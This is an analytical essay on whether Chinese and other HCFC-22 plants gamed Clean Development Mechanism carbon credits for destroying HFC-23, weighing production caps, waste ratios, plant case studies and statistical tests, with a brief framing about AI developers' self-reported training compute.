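# Detecting HFC-23 carbon-credit gaming from plant production data, and what it implies for AI compute reports

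## How destroying HFC-23 earned carbon credits

HFC-23 (trifluoromethane) is a potent greenhouse gas that forms as waste when chemical plants make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics such as Teflon. In the 2000s, nineteen plants in developing countries, most of them in China, began to burn this waste instead of venting it. Burning it earned them credits under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol scheme that rewarded emission cuts in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent not emitted, and governments and firms in richer countries bought credits to meet their own emission limits. By July 2015, the scheme had issued about 540 million credits to the nineteen plants, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016).

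To claim credits, a plant had to report how much HFC-23 it burned, and most of the reports also gave its output of HCFC-22. Around 2010, analysts used these published reports to argue that several plants ran their equipment in whatever way earned the most credits. Their argument concerned what the plants had done and whether they would have done it without the reward, and it did not depend on the figures being wrong. A related problem now arises with AI developers, who measure and report their own training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). In some jurisdictions, they report it against thresholds that carry legal duties.

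### The gas and its price tag

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Technical Support Document for Emissions of HFC-23 from Production of HCFC-22* (2009) describes the chemistry. Chloroform and hydrogen fluoride flow continuously into a reactor that contains an antimony catalyst, and fluorine atoms replace the chlorine atoms in the chloroform. One replacement gives an intermediate called HCFC-21, two give HCFC-22, and three give HFC-23. A condenser returns the HCFC-21 and leftover chloroform to the reactor to react further. This doesn't work for HFC-23, which already has one fluorine atom too many. The plant separates it from the HCFC-22, then vents it, captures it for a few minor uses or destroys it.

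The waste ratio is the number of tonnes of HFC-23 generated per tonne of HCFC-22, given as a percentage. It ranges from about 1.4% to 4%, according to *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* (2010) by the CDM Meth Panel, the experts who advised the scheme's governing board on calculation rules. The ratio depends on how hard the plant is running, the type and age of the catalyst, and other operating conditions, so an operator can influence it but cannot reduce it to zero. The panel also observed that a low ratio saves fluorine. A plant that earns no credits therefore still has a commercial reason to keep its waste down.

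Before the CDM, plants in developing countries released the gas. UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005), a paper by the secretariat of the UN climate convention, gives two reasons: the market for HFC-23 was small and shrinking, and no regulation restricted its release because the gas is not toxic. Hui (2015) notes that Chinese plants did not monitor it specifically. They had to calculate their waste ratios for the years before the scheme indirectly, from the fluorine that went in and came out.

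HFC-23 became valuable because the Kyoto Protocol allowed trade between greenhouse gases at fixed exchange rates. For its first commitment period (2008 to 2012), the treaty adopted an estimate that one kilogram of HFC-23 has the same warming effect over a hundred years as 11,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, so destroying one kilogram of HFC-23 earned 11.7 credits. Later estimates were higher (14,800 according to Munnings and colleagues), so the official rate, if anything, undervalued each tonne of gas that a plant actually kept out of the air.

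Destruction itself is simple. The plant feeds the HFC-23 into an incinerator with fuel, air and steam at 1,200 to 1,400°C. The reaction appears in Carbon Market Watch's *NOWIFA HFC-23 destruction project* (2010), a specimen project document for an invented plant:

CHF₃ + H₂O + ½ O₂ → CO₂ + 3 HF

Water absorbs the acid, and lime neutralises it. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 turns its carbon into about 0.63 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Including fuel and waste disposal, the UNFCCC paper puts total emissions at three to four tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of HFC-23, compared with the 11,700 tonnes avoided. In tests, incinerators have destroyed more than 99.99% of the gas.

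### Who published what

The CDM worked project by project. Developing countries had no emission caps under the Kyoto Protocol, so there was no national limit to measure cuts against. Each project instead needed a baseline, an estimate of what it would have emitted without the scheme. Wara describes the procedure in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2008), a legal and economic study of the early market.

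A plant's owners first wrote a project design document that described the plant, calculated the baseline, and set out how they would measure the emissions they avoided. For an HFC-23 project, it also recorded past output and past waste ratios, which set the maximum number of credits the plant could earn. The public could comment on the document, and an accredited outside firm, hired and paid by the owners, checked it. Once the host government had also approved the project, the CDM Executive Board, the scheme's governing body, registered it.

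After registration, the plant issued monitoring reports, each covering a period of weeks or months. An accredited firm verified each report against the monitoring plan and certified the result, and the Board then issued the credits. The design documents, monitoring reports and verification reports all went onto a public website, so an outsider could look up a plant's thresholds and compare them with what the plant later reported.

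The measurement rules were fairly strict. The CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, a draft of version 5 of the rulebook, required two flow meters on the HFC-23 line, checked weekly and officially calibrated every six months. The plant had to use the lower reading. If the readings differed by more than twice the meters' claimed accuracy, the plant had to find and repair the fault. A monthly laboratory test measured the gas's purity.

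All of this concerned whether the numbers were accurate. It was not the verifiers' job to ask why a plant had made a given amount of HCFC-22 in a given month. A plant that shut down on the day further output stopped earning credits had broken no rule, and the verifier had no grounds to reject its report.

### The AM0001 calculation

AM0001 set the CDM's rules for crediting HFC-23 destruction. The Board approved the first version in July 2003, based on a proposal for a plant at Ulsan in South Korea. Versions 1 and 2 did not use a plant's past output to cap its credits, so a plant could earn more credits by making more HCFC-22. It could earn credits on all the HCFC-22 it made in a year, at its lowest past ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 or 4%, whichever was less.

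The Board suspended the method in September 2004 and asked for comments. The 22 submissions included warnings that, if credits became valuable enough, a plant could profit by making extra HCFC-22 and releasing it into the air, just to earn credits for destroying the HFC-23 that came with it. DuPont and project developers also disagreed about what ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 should be credited. DuPont, which had achieved 1.3% at its American plant, argued for crediting only the ratio achieved under the world's best practice. Project developers replied that their plants could not match it. According to Wara, the Board settled on a crude compromise of 3%, roughly the average that plants in developing countries had reported.

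Version 3, approved in May 2005, admitted only existing plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and set two limits for each. The production cap was the plant's highest yearly output of HCFC-22 in that period. The cut-off ratio was its lowest yearly waste ratio in that period or 3%, whichever was lower. Plants without adequate records got a default ratio of 1.5%. Versions 4 and 5 kept this structure. Munnings and colleagues estimate that plants under versions 3 to 5 accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 in the scheme. The draft of version 5 gives more detail on "swing" plants, which could switch between HCFC-22 and older refrigerants called CFCs. It converts their past CFC output into an equivalent amount of HCFC-22 and adds it to the cap.

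Leaving out the small deduction for the incinerator's own emissions, and assuming that no law already required destruction, the yearly calculation comes to this:

Credits = 11,700 × the lesser of (a) HFC-23 destroyed and (b) cut-off ratio × creditable output

Creditable output is the plant's actual HCFC-22 production or its production cap, whichever is lower.

Project 0306, the Changshu 3F Zhonghao plant in China's Jiangsu province, shows how many credits one plant could earn. Its design document, on the UNFCCC website, applies version 3. The production cap was 30,979 tonnes and the cut-off ratio was 2.88%, so the plant could earn credits on 892 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. Multiplied by 11,700, that is about 10.4 million credits, which matches the annual projection in Munnings and colleagues. If the plant had lacked usable historical records and received the 1.5% default, its ceiling would have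 been about 5.4 million.

A smaller project, number 1105, had a much lower cut-off. In its design document, also published by the UNFCCC, a cap of 18,106.5 tonnes of HCFC-22 times a ratio of 1.64% gives 297 tonnes of HFC-23, or about 3.5 million credits. This plant could earn little more than half as many credits per tonne of HCFC-22 as project 0306.

The incentive came from the credits that each extra tonne of HCFC-22 could earn. If project 0306 is running at or above its cut-off ratio, each tonne up to the 30,979th in a crediting year earns 337 credits (2.88% of 11,700) on top of the product's price. Further tonnes earn only the product's price until the next crediting year, which starts on the anniversary of the project's start date. Few ordinary business conditions change so abruptly on a date and at a quantity that outsiders can look up in advance.

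The waste ratio also had a cut-off, below which each extra kilogram of HFC-23 within the production cap earned 11.7 credits. At project 0306, a ratio of 2% would have earned about 103 fewer credits per tonne of HCFC-22 than a ratio at the cut-off. Extra waste beyond that point earned nothing and used up some fluorine.

The credits issued to project 0306 are consistent with a yearly cap that the plant could reach before the year ended. In the 94 days from 22 December 2010, the start of a crediting year, the plant earned 4,013,175 credits, according to UNFCCC's *Project for HFC23 Decomposition at Changshu 3F Zhonghao New Chemical Materials*. At that pace it would reach the cap in about eight months. In an earlier crediting year, the UNFCCC record shows 3,260,020 credits for the three months to 25 September 2009 and none for the remaining twelve weeks. The record gives no reason for the zero,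 but a natural inference is that the plant had reached its cap.

### What a kilogram of HCFC-22 was worth

Wara estimated that a plant's net income from credits was more than twice its revenue from selling HCFC-22, its main product. He assumed a waste ratio of 3% and a price of €10 per credit. Each kilogram of HCFC-22 then comes with 0.03 kilograms of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 0.351 credits worth €3.51. Subtracting his estimate of €0.09 for destruction leaves about €3.42. The HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1.60 at the end of 2005, a price Wara got from an expert at DuPont.

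His cost figures do not quite add up. The table in his article lists an investment of €3 million at 8% interest and running costs of €200,000 a year, and gives a total of €590,000 a year. But 8% of €3 million is €240,000, as his footnote says, which makes the total €440,000. Repayment of the capital might explain the difference, although he does not mention it. For an incinerator that burns 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, the lower total would reduce the cost from €0.09 to about €0.07 per kilogram of HCFC-22, a negligible change compared with the €3.51 of credits.

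The price of credits matters much more. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that a World Bank facility had contracted for almost 130 million credits, worth €775 million, from project 0306 and one other Chinese plant (EIA 2010). That is about €6 a credit. At that price, a kilogram of HCFC-22 in Wara's example earns €2.11 before costs, still more than the product's price. The UNFCCC paper had reached a similar conclusion in 2005, assuming a ratio of 2.9% and a much higher destruction cost. It found net revenue of $1.50 per kilogram of HCFC-22 at $5 a credit and about $3.17 at $10. HCFC-22 then sold for $1 to $2 a kilogram.

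China taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65%, intending to spend the proceeds on sustainable development. On Wara's figures, a Chinese plant would keep €1.23 of the €3.51, or €1.14 after paying for destruction, which is about 71% of the price of HCFC-22. Wara says 60%, but his inputs do not produce that figure. At €6 a credit, the plant would keep roughly €0.65.

So the tax considerably weakened the incentive but did not remove it. A Chinese plant below its cap could sell HCFC-22 for less than it cost to make and still profit. Beyond the cap it earned only the sale price, so it had reason to keep producing if the market offered a healthy margin on HCFC-22 and to stop if the margin was thin or negative. The size of the subsidy is not enough to establish how any particular plant behaved, but it does show that operators had a great deal to gain by paying attention to the rules.

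### Strategic operation and false reporting

A plant could respond to such a reward with strategic operation or false reporting. Strategic operation means changing real behaviour to gain from a rule and reporting that behaviour truthfully. False reporting means stating numbers that do not match what happened.

Project 767, also in China, is an apparent case of strategic operation. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to tighten the rules, reports that the plant made a fairly steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its production cap, then cut back or shut down, and started up again on the first day of its next crediting year. Every figure in the plant's reports could be accurate, but the complaint is that the plant seems to have scheduled production around the credits rather than demand for the refrigerant.

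A plant could report falsely by, for example, burning 800 tonnes of HFC-23 and reporting 892. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* of November 2010 describes a subtler possibility. Nothing in AM0001 prevented an operator from measuring the concentration of HFC-23 in the waste stream several times and choosing the most attractive result. Even if each reading were genuine, the reported figure would misstate what the plant had produced. The summary offers this as one possible explanation for why waste ratios had drifted towards similar values, but it does not accuse any plant of doing it.

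Accurate production data can reveal strategic operation, because anyone can compare a plant's output with the cap and the crediting calendar. Production data are poor evidence of false reporting, because a plant that fell short of its cap and overstated its output to reach it would publish much the same yearly total as a plant that really produced up to the cap. Telling the two apart takes other information, such as sales records, purchases of chloroform and hydrogen fluoride, or measurements of the gas in the air.

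Some strategic operation also cannot be detected from production data. The production cap applied to a whole site, and a plant's cut-off ratio stayed the same when its equipment changed. An operator could therefore replace the production line that its ratio was based on with a newer one and keep claiming credits at the old ratio. The Executive Board concedes in its summary that this "cannot be detected in the monitoring reports", even when every number in them is correct.

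## What HCFC-22 production figures showed

The argument that credits drove production rests mainly on one dataset. Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, compiled it for its March 2010 request to revise AM0001. The group took each plant's cap from the design documents of the 19 registered projects, and later output from the monitoring reports of the 17 projects that had received credits by 10 February 2010. (The request gives the number of monitoring reports as 163 in one place and 162 in another.) In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, published in *Climate Policy*, Schneider (2011) made the same case, concluding that total HCFC-22 output "appears to be determined mainly by CDM rules".

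Six of the 19 design documents give no past HCFC-22 output, according to a supplement to the request, Carbon Market Watch's *REV0186* (2010). Munnings and colleagues later had to leave out five projects whose documents lacked output figures or waste ratios. Formats and reporting periods also differed from plant to plant. The most serious limit is that only plants in the scheme published figures, so nobody could compare them with similar plants that earned no credits.

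### Growth before crediting

A plant's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004 set its production cap, so an owner who foresaw the rule could have produced more in those years to raise the cap. Wara looked for signs of this in seven plants that had published several years of past output. Their output grew by 50% from 2002 to 2004, while market analysts had predicted 33% growth for developing countries as a whole. He seems to have doubled yearly rates of 25% and 16.5% to get these totals, but compounding them gives 56% and 36%, which leaves a similar gap. Wara suspected that manufacturers had expanded existing plants to earn more credits, but he wrote that it was impossible to tell from public information whether demand or expected credits had caused the growth.

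His comparison relies on a forecast that was too low. According to government figures that Carbon Market Watch collected, developing countries made 117,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2000, 175,000 in 2002 and 542,000 in 2008. Output grew by half between 2000 and 2002, before the Board had approved any method for crediting HFC-23, and by about 21% a year from 2002 to 2008. The seven plants' 25% is still higher than that, but only by about half as much as it exceeds the forecast.

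Two large plants also pull the average up. The World Bank's *Analysis of HCFC-22 Production and Ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22* (2010) gives yearly figures for project 0306 and for project 0011, the Jiangsu Meilan plant, also in China. Both more than doubled their output between 2002 and 2004, project 0306 from 14,376 to 30,979 tonnes and project 0011 from 12,371 to 25,149. Wara's seven plants include both, and if his 50% is a simple average, these two account for more than half of it. Project 0011 started its two production units only in 2001, so some of its growth may just have been a new plant building up production.

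Output in 2005 is a better test of whether the plant inflated its 2004 output to get a high cap. By 2005 extra output could no longer raise the cap, and project 0306 did not start earning credits until December 2006, so a plant that had inflated its output would have had good reason to cut back. Instead, output rose 21% from 2004 to 2005, and in 2006 it was still 15% above the 2004 level. The plant's operators gave both figures to the World Bank, which was trustee of a fund that had agreed to buy the plant's credits. Even so, the figures fit rising demand better than a temporary push to raise the cap.

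The panel that advised the CDM Executive Board found a similar pattern across the whole group but called the picture inconclusive. In its November 2010 summary, it reported that 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year of the historical period. If output had fluctuated over the three years with no trend, each plant would have had a one-in-three chance of peaking in the last year, and the chance of 14 or more doing so would have been about 1 in 2,600. But in an industry growing by a fifth each year, most plants would peak in the last year whatever the rules were.

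Some plants had also switched from making CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol was phasing out, to making HCFC-22. Wara pointed out that a plant expecting even $3 to $5 per credit would have had reason to make HCFC-22 almost full time. But the phase-out also gave plants a reason to switch, and switching before 2005 did little to raise a plant's cap because the cap also counted past CFC output.

The dates are also evidence against deliberate inflation. The cap on output first appeared in version 3 of AM0001, in May 2005, after the historical period had ended, although Munnings and colleagues write that operators learned during that period that their behaviour in it would set their baselines. Operators might have guessed that such a rule was coming, especially after the Board suspended the method in September 2004, but little of the period was left by then.

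Owners who wrote their design documents after May 2005 did know the rule. Each extra tonne claimed for their best year would raise the number of credits they could earn in every later year. They therefore had more incentive to misreport the historical figures than to influence them through strategic operation. Accredited firms checked the documents, and none of the critics accused a plant of inventing its past output.

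Carbon Market Watch found one discrepancy. The 13 plants that gave figures for 2002 reported a total of 147,000 tonnes, while governments reported 175,000 tonnes for all developing countries. That leaves less than 30,000 tonnes for at least eight other plants, which the group thought questionable. Either the governments' total was too low or the plants' figures were too high, and it is impossible to tell which from this comparison. A comparison for 2004 would be more useful, because most of the caps were based on that year.

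### What a plant at its cap would have done without credits

Once crediting began, each plant knew its cap to the tonne. If a tonne of HCFC-22 sells for *p* and each further tonne costs more to make than the one before, a plant without credits produces until the next tonne would cost more than *p*. If the credits for each tonne are worth *s*, the plant receives *p* + *s* for each tonne up to the cap and only *p* for each tonne beyond it.

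A plant that would have gone past its cap anyway has no reason to change its total output, because its last tonnes earn the same as before. A plant that would have stopped short of the cap now has a reason to keep producing until the next tonne would cost more than *p* + *s* or it reaches the cap. So a plant that stops at its cap because of the credits would have made less without them.

There is an important exception. A plant that cannot physically make more than its cap will also end up there, with or without credits.

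The CDM Meth Panel reviewed the monitoring reports in June 2010. In its note, it counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap, two that produced less than the cap and six that produced more. These add up to 20, although the same note mentions 22 registered projects and the panel's later summary has 19. The note does not name the plants or define how close to the cap production had to be to count as stopping there.

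Carbon Market Watch had described much the same pattern in the request, with yearly output very often exactly at the cap or a few per cent above it. The group named projects 115 and 807 as the two that had stayed below their caps for several years. It said they could have earned more by raising output, if they had the equipment, and suggested that their operators might not have noticed the incentive or might not have wanted to act on it. These two plants show that a large reward did not always bring output up to the cap.

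The panel's November summary gives an innocent explanation for the plants whose production matched their caps. Each cap was the plant's highest annual output from a period when demand was rising quickly. A plant already running at full capacity in 2004 would therefore have a cap close to its physical limit, and would keep producing about that amount even if its operators ignored the credits.

The World Bank made a similar argument in a public question-and-answer document in August 2010, saying that plants had operated closer to their capacity. The Environmental Investigation Agency replied in *Ethically Bankrupt*, which Carbon Market Watch put on its website, that the Bank had given no production data to support this. The objection is fair. Testing the Bank's explanation would require comparing each plant's cap with its capacity. Output at the cap would be little evidence of gaming if the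 two were nearly equal, but capacity would not explain why a plant that could have made far more still stopped at the cap every year.

### Two plants that went past their caps

The World Bank had already made this comparison, in an internal analysis dated 18 June 2010, for the two plants whose credits its fund was buying. Both plants had the capacity to exceed their caps, because their 2004 output, which set the caps, was 77% of stated capacity at project 0306 and 84% at project 0011.

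| Year | Project 0306: output as % of cap | Project 0306: output as % of capacity | Project 0011: output as % of cap | Project 0011: output as % of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 84 |
| 2005 | 121 | 93 | no figure | no figure |
| 2006 | 115 | 88 | no figure | no figure |
| 2007 | 125 | 97 | 135 | 113 |
| 2008 | 120 | 93 | 110 | 92 |
| 2009 | 130 | 100 | 106 | 89 |

The World Bank concluded that the cap did not appear to control production at either plant. The crediting record for project 0306 supports this. In both 2007 and 2009, the plant claimed no credits for the last twelve weeks of its crediting year, so it had used up its cap after about 278 days. Its production for the year would have been 100% of the cap if it had then shut down, and about 131% if it had continued at the same pace. The World Bank reported 125% for 2007 and 130% for 2009, so the plant must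 have run at nearly its normal rate through those twelve weeks.

The evidence from Project 0011 is less clear. Its output fell from 135% of the cap to 106% over three years, although by 2009 it had spare capacity. On the 2009 figure alone, it would look like one of the plants that Carbon Market Watch described as a few per cent above the cap. In 2007 it produced 113% of its capacity, so the "capacity" in a design document was a nominal figure that a plant could exceed.

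The two plants show that large plants in the scheme could sell HCFC-22 profitably without credits, or at least chose to keep making it, but they cannot show what happened at the other seventeen. This matters for a theoretical argument in Calel (2011), a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, which builds on Schneider's finding that the CDM rules set output.

In Calel's model, a developer first decides whether to produce, and the Board then decides whether to issue credits. Once the plant is running, the Board prefers to issue them, because otherwise the plant will release the waste gas. The developer foresees this and produces. The Board therefore rewards production that would not have happened without the scheme, even if it knows this. But the model applies only to plants that would not produce without credits, so it does not fit Project 0306, which kept producing when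 there were no credits to earn.

### Project 767

Project 767, at the Zhonghao Chenguang Research Institute of Chemical Industry, fits the pattern of gaming much better. The plant cut back or stopped production when it reached its cap, then restarted on 1 May, when its next crediting year began. Carbon Market Watch's request includes a chart of the plant's daily output, which reveals much more than a yearly total. A plant that happened to sell exactly its cap's worth of HCFC-22 would have no reason to restart on that date.

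The size of the cap helps to explain the pattern. Munnings and colleagues list a projected 2.1 million credits a year for the project, which corresponds to a cap of about 6,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at a cut-off ratio of 3%. At 17.5 tonnes a day, the middle of its usual range, the plant would reach that cap in a little over eleven months, a few weeks before the next crediting year. Carbon Market Watch reports that the plant shut down completely for a time in April 2008.

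A few weeks is also a plausible length for annual maintenance, and the panel suggested that plants might schedule their regular maintenance for after they reached the cap. This would be a mild form of strategic operation, since the operator would still be choosing the date to suit the credits. If the plant had to close for three weeks a year anyway, moving the closure to April would not increase its annual HCFC-22 production.

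The daily figures cannot fully distinguish a shutdown for maintenance from one made because production was no longer profitable. Records from before the scheme could help by showing when the plant used to close for maintenance and for how long. The length of the shutdown could also help, because maintenance should take about the same time each year, whereas a shutdown to wait for new credits would last longer in years when the plant reached the cap earlier. By February 2010 the project had been through only two changes of crediting year, so there was little to compare.

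Munnings and colleagues doubted that the case was typical. Among the twelve projects they analysed, they found only two, project 767 and project 151 in Mexico, where monthly output fell below 25% of its average after the plant had reached the cap. This test detects only long or nearly complete stops, so its result can't be compared directly with the panel's count of twelve plants that stopped at the cap. A plant that closes for ten days still shows about two thirds of its normal output in monthly data, and a plant that spreads its production to reach the cap in the last week of the year shows no drop at all.

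They also compared project 767 with project 838, which started in the same month and had the same crediting year. Project 838's output did not drop sharply towards the end of April. They concluded that the drops at project 767 might be random or come from maintenance or other events unrelated to the CDM rules. The comparison would be stronger if they had shown that project 838 reached its cap early. If it did not, its operator had no reason to stop production, and its steady output is weak evidence of why project 767 stopped.

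### Prices and overcapacity in 2008

If demand had set output at the CDM plants, they should have cut back when the market weakened in 2008. The price of HCFC-22 in China fell that year from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne, the lowest on record, according to a Chinese appliance magazine that Carbon Market Watch cites. Raw materials became more expensive at the same time, and two factories told the magazine that production was not profitable.

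At such prices, credits could easily determine whether a tonne of HCFC-22 was worth making. The lowest price, 8,000 yuan a tonne, was between €0.80 and €0.90 a kilogram. For a Chinese plant below its cap, credits sold at €6 each added about €0.65 a kilogram after tax and the cost of destroying the HFC-23.

Carbon Market Watch suggested that the credits had helped to lower the price of HCFC-22 by encouraging plants to make more than they could otherwise sell. There were other reasons for a fall. Some countries, including China, had largely completed their switch from CFCs to HCFCs, and manufacturers were starting to move away from HCFC-22 ahead of an American ban on importing appliances that used it. Production for refrigerants and similar uses in developing countries fell between 2007 and 2008, but production for chemical feedstock rose enough to make up for it. We can't tell from the price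 alone how much of the surplus came from the CDM.

The panel reported that HCFC-22 plants in China, both inside and outside the scheme, ran at about 60 to 70% of capacity in 2008. It said that without the credits, the CDM plants might have cut production further and left more of the market to newer, more efficient plants. The World Bank's two plants, however, both ran above 90% of capacity that year. They also produced 10% and 20% more than their caps, so credits cannot explain their last few thousand tonnes. Plant-by-plant figures for 2008 would have shown whether the other plants kept to their caps in a weak market, which would be much stronger evidence than the same behaviour in a boom.

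National production totals are no substitute for plant data. Plants in the CDM made about a third of the world's HCFC-22, plants in developing countries outside it made another third, and industrialised countries made the rest. Carbon Market Watch thought it unlikely that CDM plants were making HCFC-22 just to vent it, because they could sell it. If credits led them to make more, other plants would probably sell less, so total output would hardly change even though production had moved to the plants with credits.

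### How a bunching estimate works

Carbon Market Watch wrote that so many plants were very unlikely to have matched their caps by chance, but the request contains no formal test. The natural one is a bunching estimate, a method that economists use to study taxpayers whose incomes cluster just where a tax rate changes. It measures how many more observations lie near a threshold than a smooth distribution would put there. For the HCFC-22 plants, it would work like this:

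1. Divide each plant's output in each crediting year by its cap. The result is 1 for a plant exactly at its cap, whatever its size.
2. Sort these plant-years into narrow bins, say 0.02 wide, and count how many fall in each.
3. Set aside a window around 1, for example from 0.98 to 1.04. It extends further above the cap than below because an operator who wants every credit will prefer to overshoot slightly.
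4. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts in all the other bins.
5. Use the curve to predict the count in each bin inside the window.
6. Subtract the predicted counts from the actual ones and add up the differences.

In symbols, the excess is

B = Σ (nⱼ − ĉⱼ)

where nⱼ is the actual count in bin j, ĉⱼ is the count that the curve predicts, and the sum runs over the bins in the window. Dividing B by the average predicted count per bin gives a relative measure that allows comparison between datasets.

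As a made-up example, suppose 18 of 60 plant-years fall in the window and the curve predicts 5. The excess is 13. The window has three bins with an average predicted count of 1.67, so the relative excess is about 7.8. To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst repeatedly samples plants at random with replacement and reruns the whole calculation on each sample. The analyst must sample whole plants rather than individual plant-years, because different years at the same plant are not independent.

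Plants that raised output to the cap to earn credits are missing from the bins below it, so the curve may predict too few plants in those bins. Analysts often correct for this by adjusting the curve until the predicted total equals the actual number of observations. The correction is only partial here, because plants that remain below their caps may also have raised their output.

### What nineteen plants can support

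There were far too few observations for this method to work well. More than 160 monitoring reports existed, but the cap applied to a whole year, so several reports from one plant make up a single observation. Going by their start dates, the twelve projects that Munnings and colleagues analysed had completed only 28 crediting years in total by February 2010, which is too few for a reliable curve when spread over dozens of bins. Munnings and colleagues wrote that the question needed statistical tests and that there were not yet enough data for them.

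Simpler tests need less data. Suppose that, without the credits, a plant's output would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 80% and 130% of its cap. It would then have a 6% chance of landing in a given range three percentage points wide, so we would expect one or two plants out of 20 to land there. If the twelve that the panel counted were within three points of their caps, the odds against that happening by chance would be more than a billion to one.

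Such a result would confirm what Carbon Market Watch said about chance, but the main rival explanation is limited capacity. Each plant's cap was its own past maximum production, so plants may cluster around it because they cannot make much more. A tax threshold, by contrast, is the same for everyone and unrelated to what a particular person can earn. A bunching estimate for these plants would therefore have to exclude any plant whose cap was close to its capacity, which would shrink an already small sample.

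The start dates of the crediting years provide a better test, because they had nothing to do with capacity and differed from plant to plant. Munnings and colleagues list crediting years that began in April at projects 868 and 1947, in May at 767 and 1105, in June at 151, in August at 193, in September at 1194, and between November and January at the other five. If plants stopped and restarted because of the seasons, holidays or a slump in demand, they should have done so at roughly the same time of year, whereas if they were responding to the credits, each should have restarted when its own crediting year began.

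An analyst could measure how much each plant's output rose from the 30 days before that date to the 30 days after it, average the rises across plants, and then repeat the calculation thousands of times with random dates. If hardly any of the random sets gave as large a rise as the real dates, the crediting calendar would be the likely cause. The test needs daily output, or at least figures for short periods, but it does not need many plants, because each plant is compared with itself. Plants that kept running after they reached the cap, such as project 0306, should stay in the sample, since leaving them out would exaggerate how common the behaviour was.

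A clear result would show that plants timed their production to suit the credits. It would not show how much less HCFC-22 they would have made without the credits, since production would rise in the same way at a plant that had only moved its annual maintenance. It also would not detect false reporting, because a plant could make up figures that show the same pattern.

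## Waste ratios held just above the credited rate

Hardly anyone bought HFC-23, so demand can't explain the plants' waste ratios the way demand for refrigerant could explain much of their HCFC-22 output. Before the CDM, a plant had no reason to make more HFC-23 than it had to. Under AM0001, a plant whose ratio fell below its cut-off lost credits, so an operator who could control the ratio had a reason to stop reducing it. Carbon Market Watch searched the monitoring reports for signs of this and found that most plants ran at or just above their cut-off ratios.

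### What an operator can change

Wara notes that a plant can reduce the share of HFC-23 by changing the reaction conditions. According to the CDM Executive Board's summary, many plants could control the waste ratio through operational measures and lower it over time.

Equipment limits how far such measures can go. According to the summary, the design of key equipment, including the catalyst, reactor and distillation column, strongly affects the ratio. Swing plants, which were also built to make CFCs, are harder to optimise. Carbon Market Watch cites a technical panel under the Montreal Protocol that expected them to have waste ratios of 3 to 4%. Carbon Market Watch also compared five projects that described themselves as swing plants with four that said they were not. The swing plants' ratios averaged about half a percentage point higher, both before and after crediting began.

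Without credits, HFC-23 is a waste of raw materials. Based on molecular weights, making each tonne uses about 1.7 tonnes of chloroform and 0.86 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride. The same chloroform could have made about 1.2 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth roughly €2,000 at the 2005 price of €1.60 a kilogram. According to Wara, almost all plants had monitored their waste ratios for this reason.

The Montreal Protocol's technical panel gave 1.4% as best practice, close to the 1.3% at DuPont's American plant. A study that Munnings and colleagues cite found that American plants ranged from 1.5% to 3% even after optimising their process, so not every plant could match that. But one Chinese plant in the CDM ran at 1.1% during a period when it could earn no credits, so ratios well below 3% were also possible outside rich countries.

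### Ratios before crediting

Eighteen of the nineteen design documents gave past waste ratios. They ranged from 1.64% at project 1105 to 5.44% at project 0193, both in 2003, according to Carbon Market Watch. The average was 3.21% weighted by production and 3.15% unweighted. The group listed the yearly ratios of three plants that had done better than average, and in each case the lowest yearly ratio became the cut-off.

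| Project | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | Cut-off ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1105 | 1.87% | 1.64% | 1.84% | 1.64% |
| 0232 | 2.59% | 2.47% | 2.37% | 2.37% |
| 0151 | 2.46% | 2.53% | 2.44% | 2.44% |

Wara thought the historical ratios were already suspicious. He wrote that the baseline data from the nineteen plants averaged 2.99%, just under the 3% limit. He thought the owners may have been aiming for 3%, and that at the least they had been less concerned with minimising waste than manufacturers in rich countries.

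Wara's average almost certainly does not cover nineteen plants. A footnote in the same article gives the average for the first ten as 2.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points. His 2006 working paper gave the same two figures for eleven plants, the number then in the scheme. He seems to have reused the result after the other plants joined. Carbon Market Watch's unweighted average for eighteen projects, 3.15%, is above the limit.

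The high standard deviation also counts against his suspicion, because plants aiming for 3% should have had similar ratios. With only ten plants and that much scatter, the average has a standard error of about 0.18 points, so it could easily have been near 3% by coincidence.

### Ratios once crediting began

Seventeen projects had received credits by February 2010. Carbon Market Watch found that eleven of them ran at fairly constant ratios that just met or slightly exceeded their cut-offs. It charted projects 0232 and 0306 and reported very similar behaviour at projects 0011, 0193, 0549, 0550, 0767, 0807, 0838, 0868 and 1194. It said the ratio at most plants had varied much more between 2000 and 2004.

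Two of the eleven plants had lowered their waste ratios and then stopped just above the cut-off. Project 0232's ratio fell by about a tenth of a percentage point a year, from 2.59% to 2.37%, and stopped falling shortly before it would have dropped below the cut-off. Project 0193 reported 5.44% in 2003, and AM0001 allowed no cut-off above 3%, so the plant must have reduced its ratio by more than two percentage points to end up just above its cut-off. An operator who wanted to save raw materials without losing credits would be expected to do this, but two plants with three or fewer published years of data each are weak evidence.

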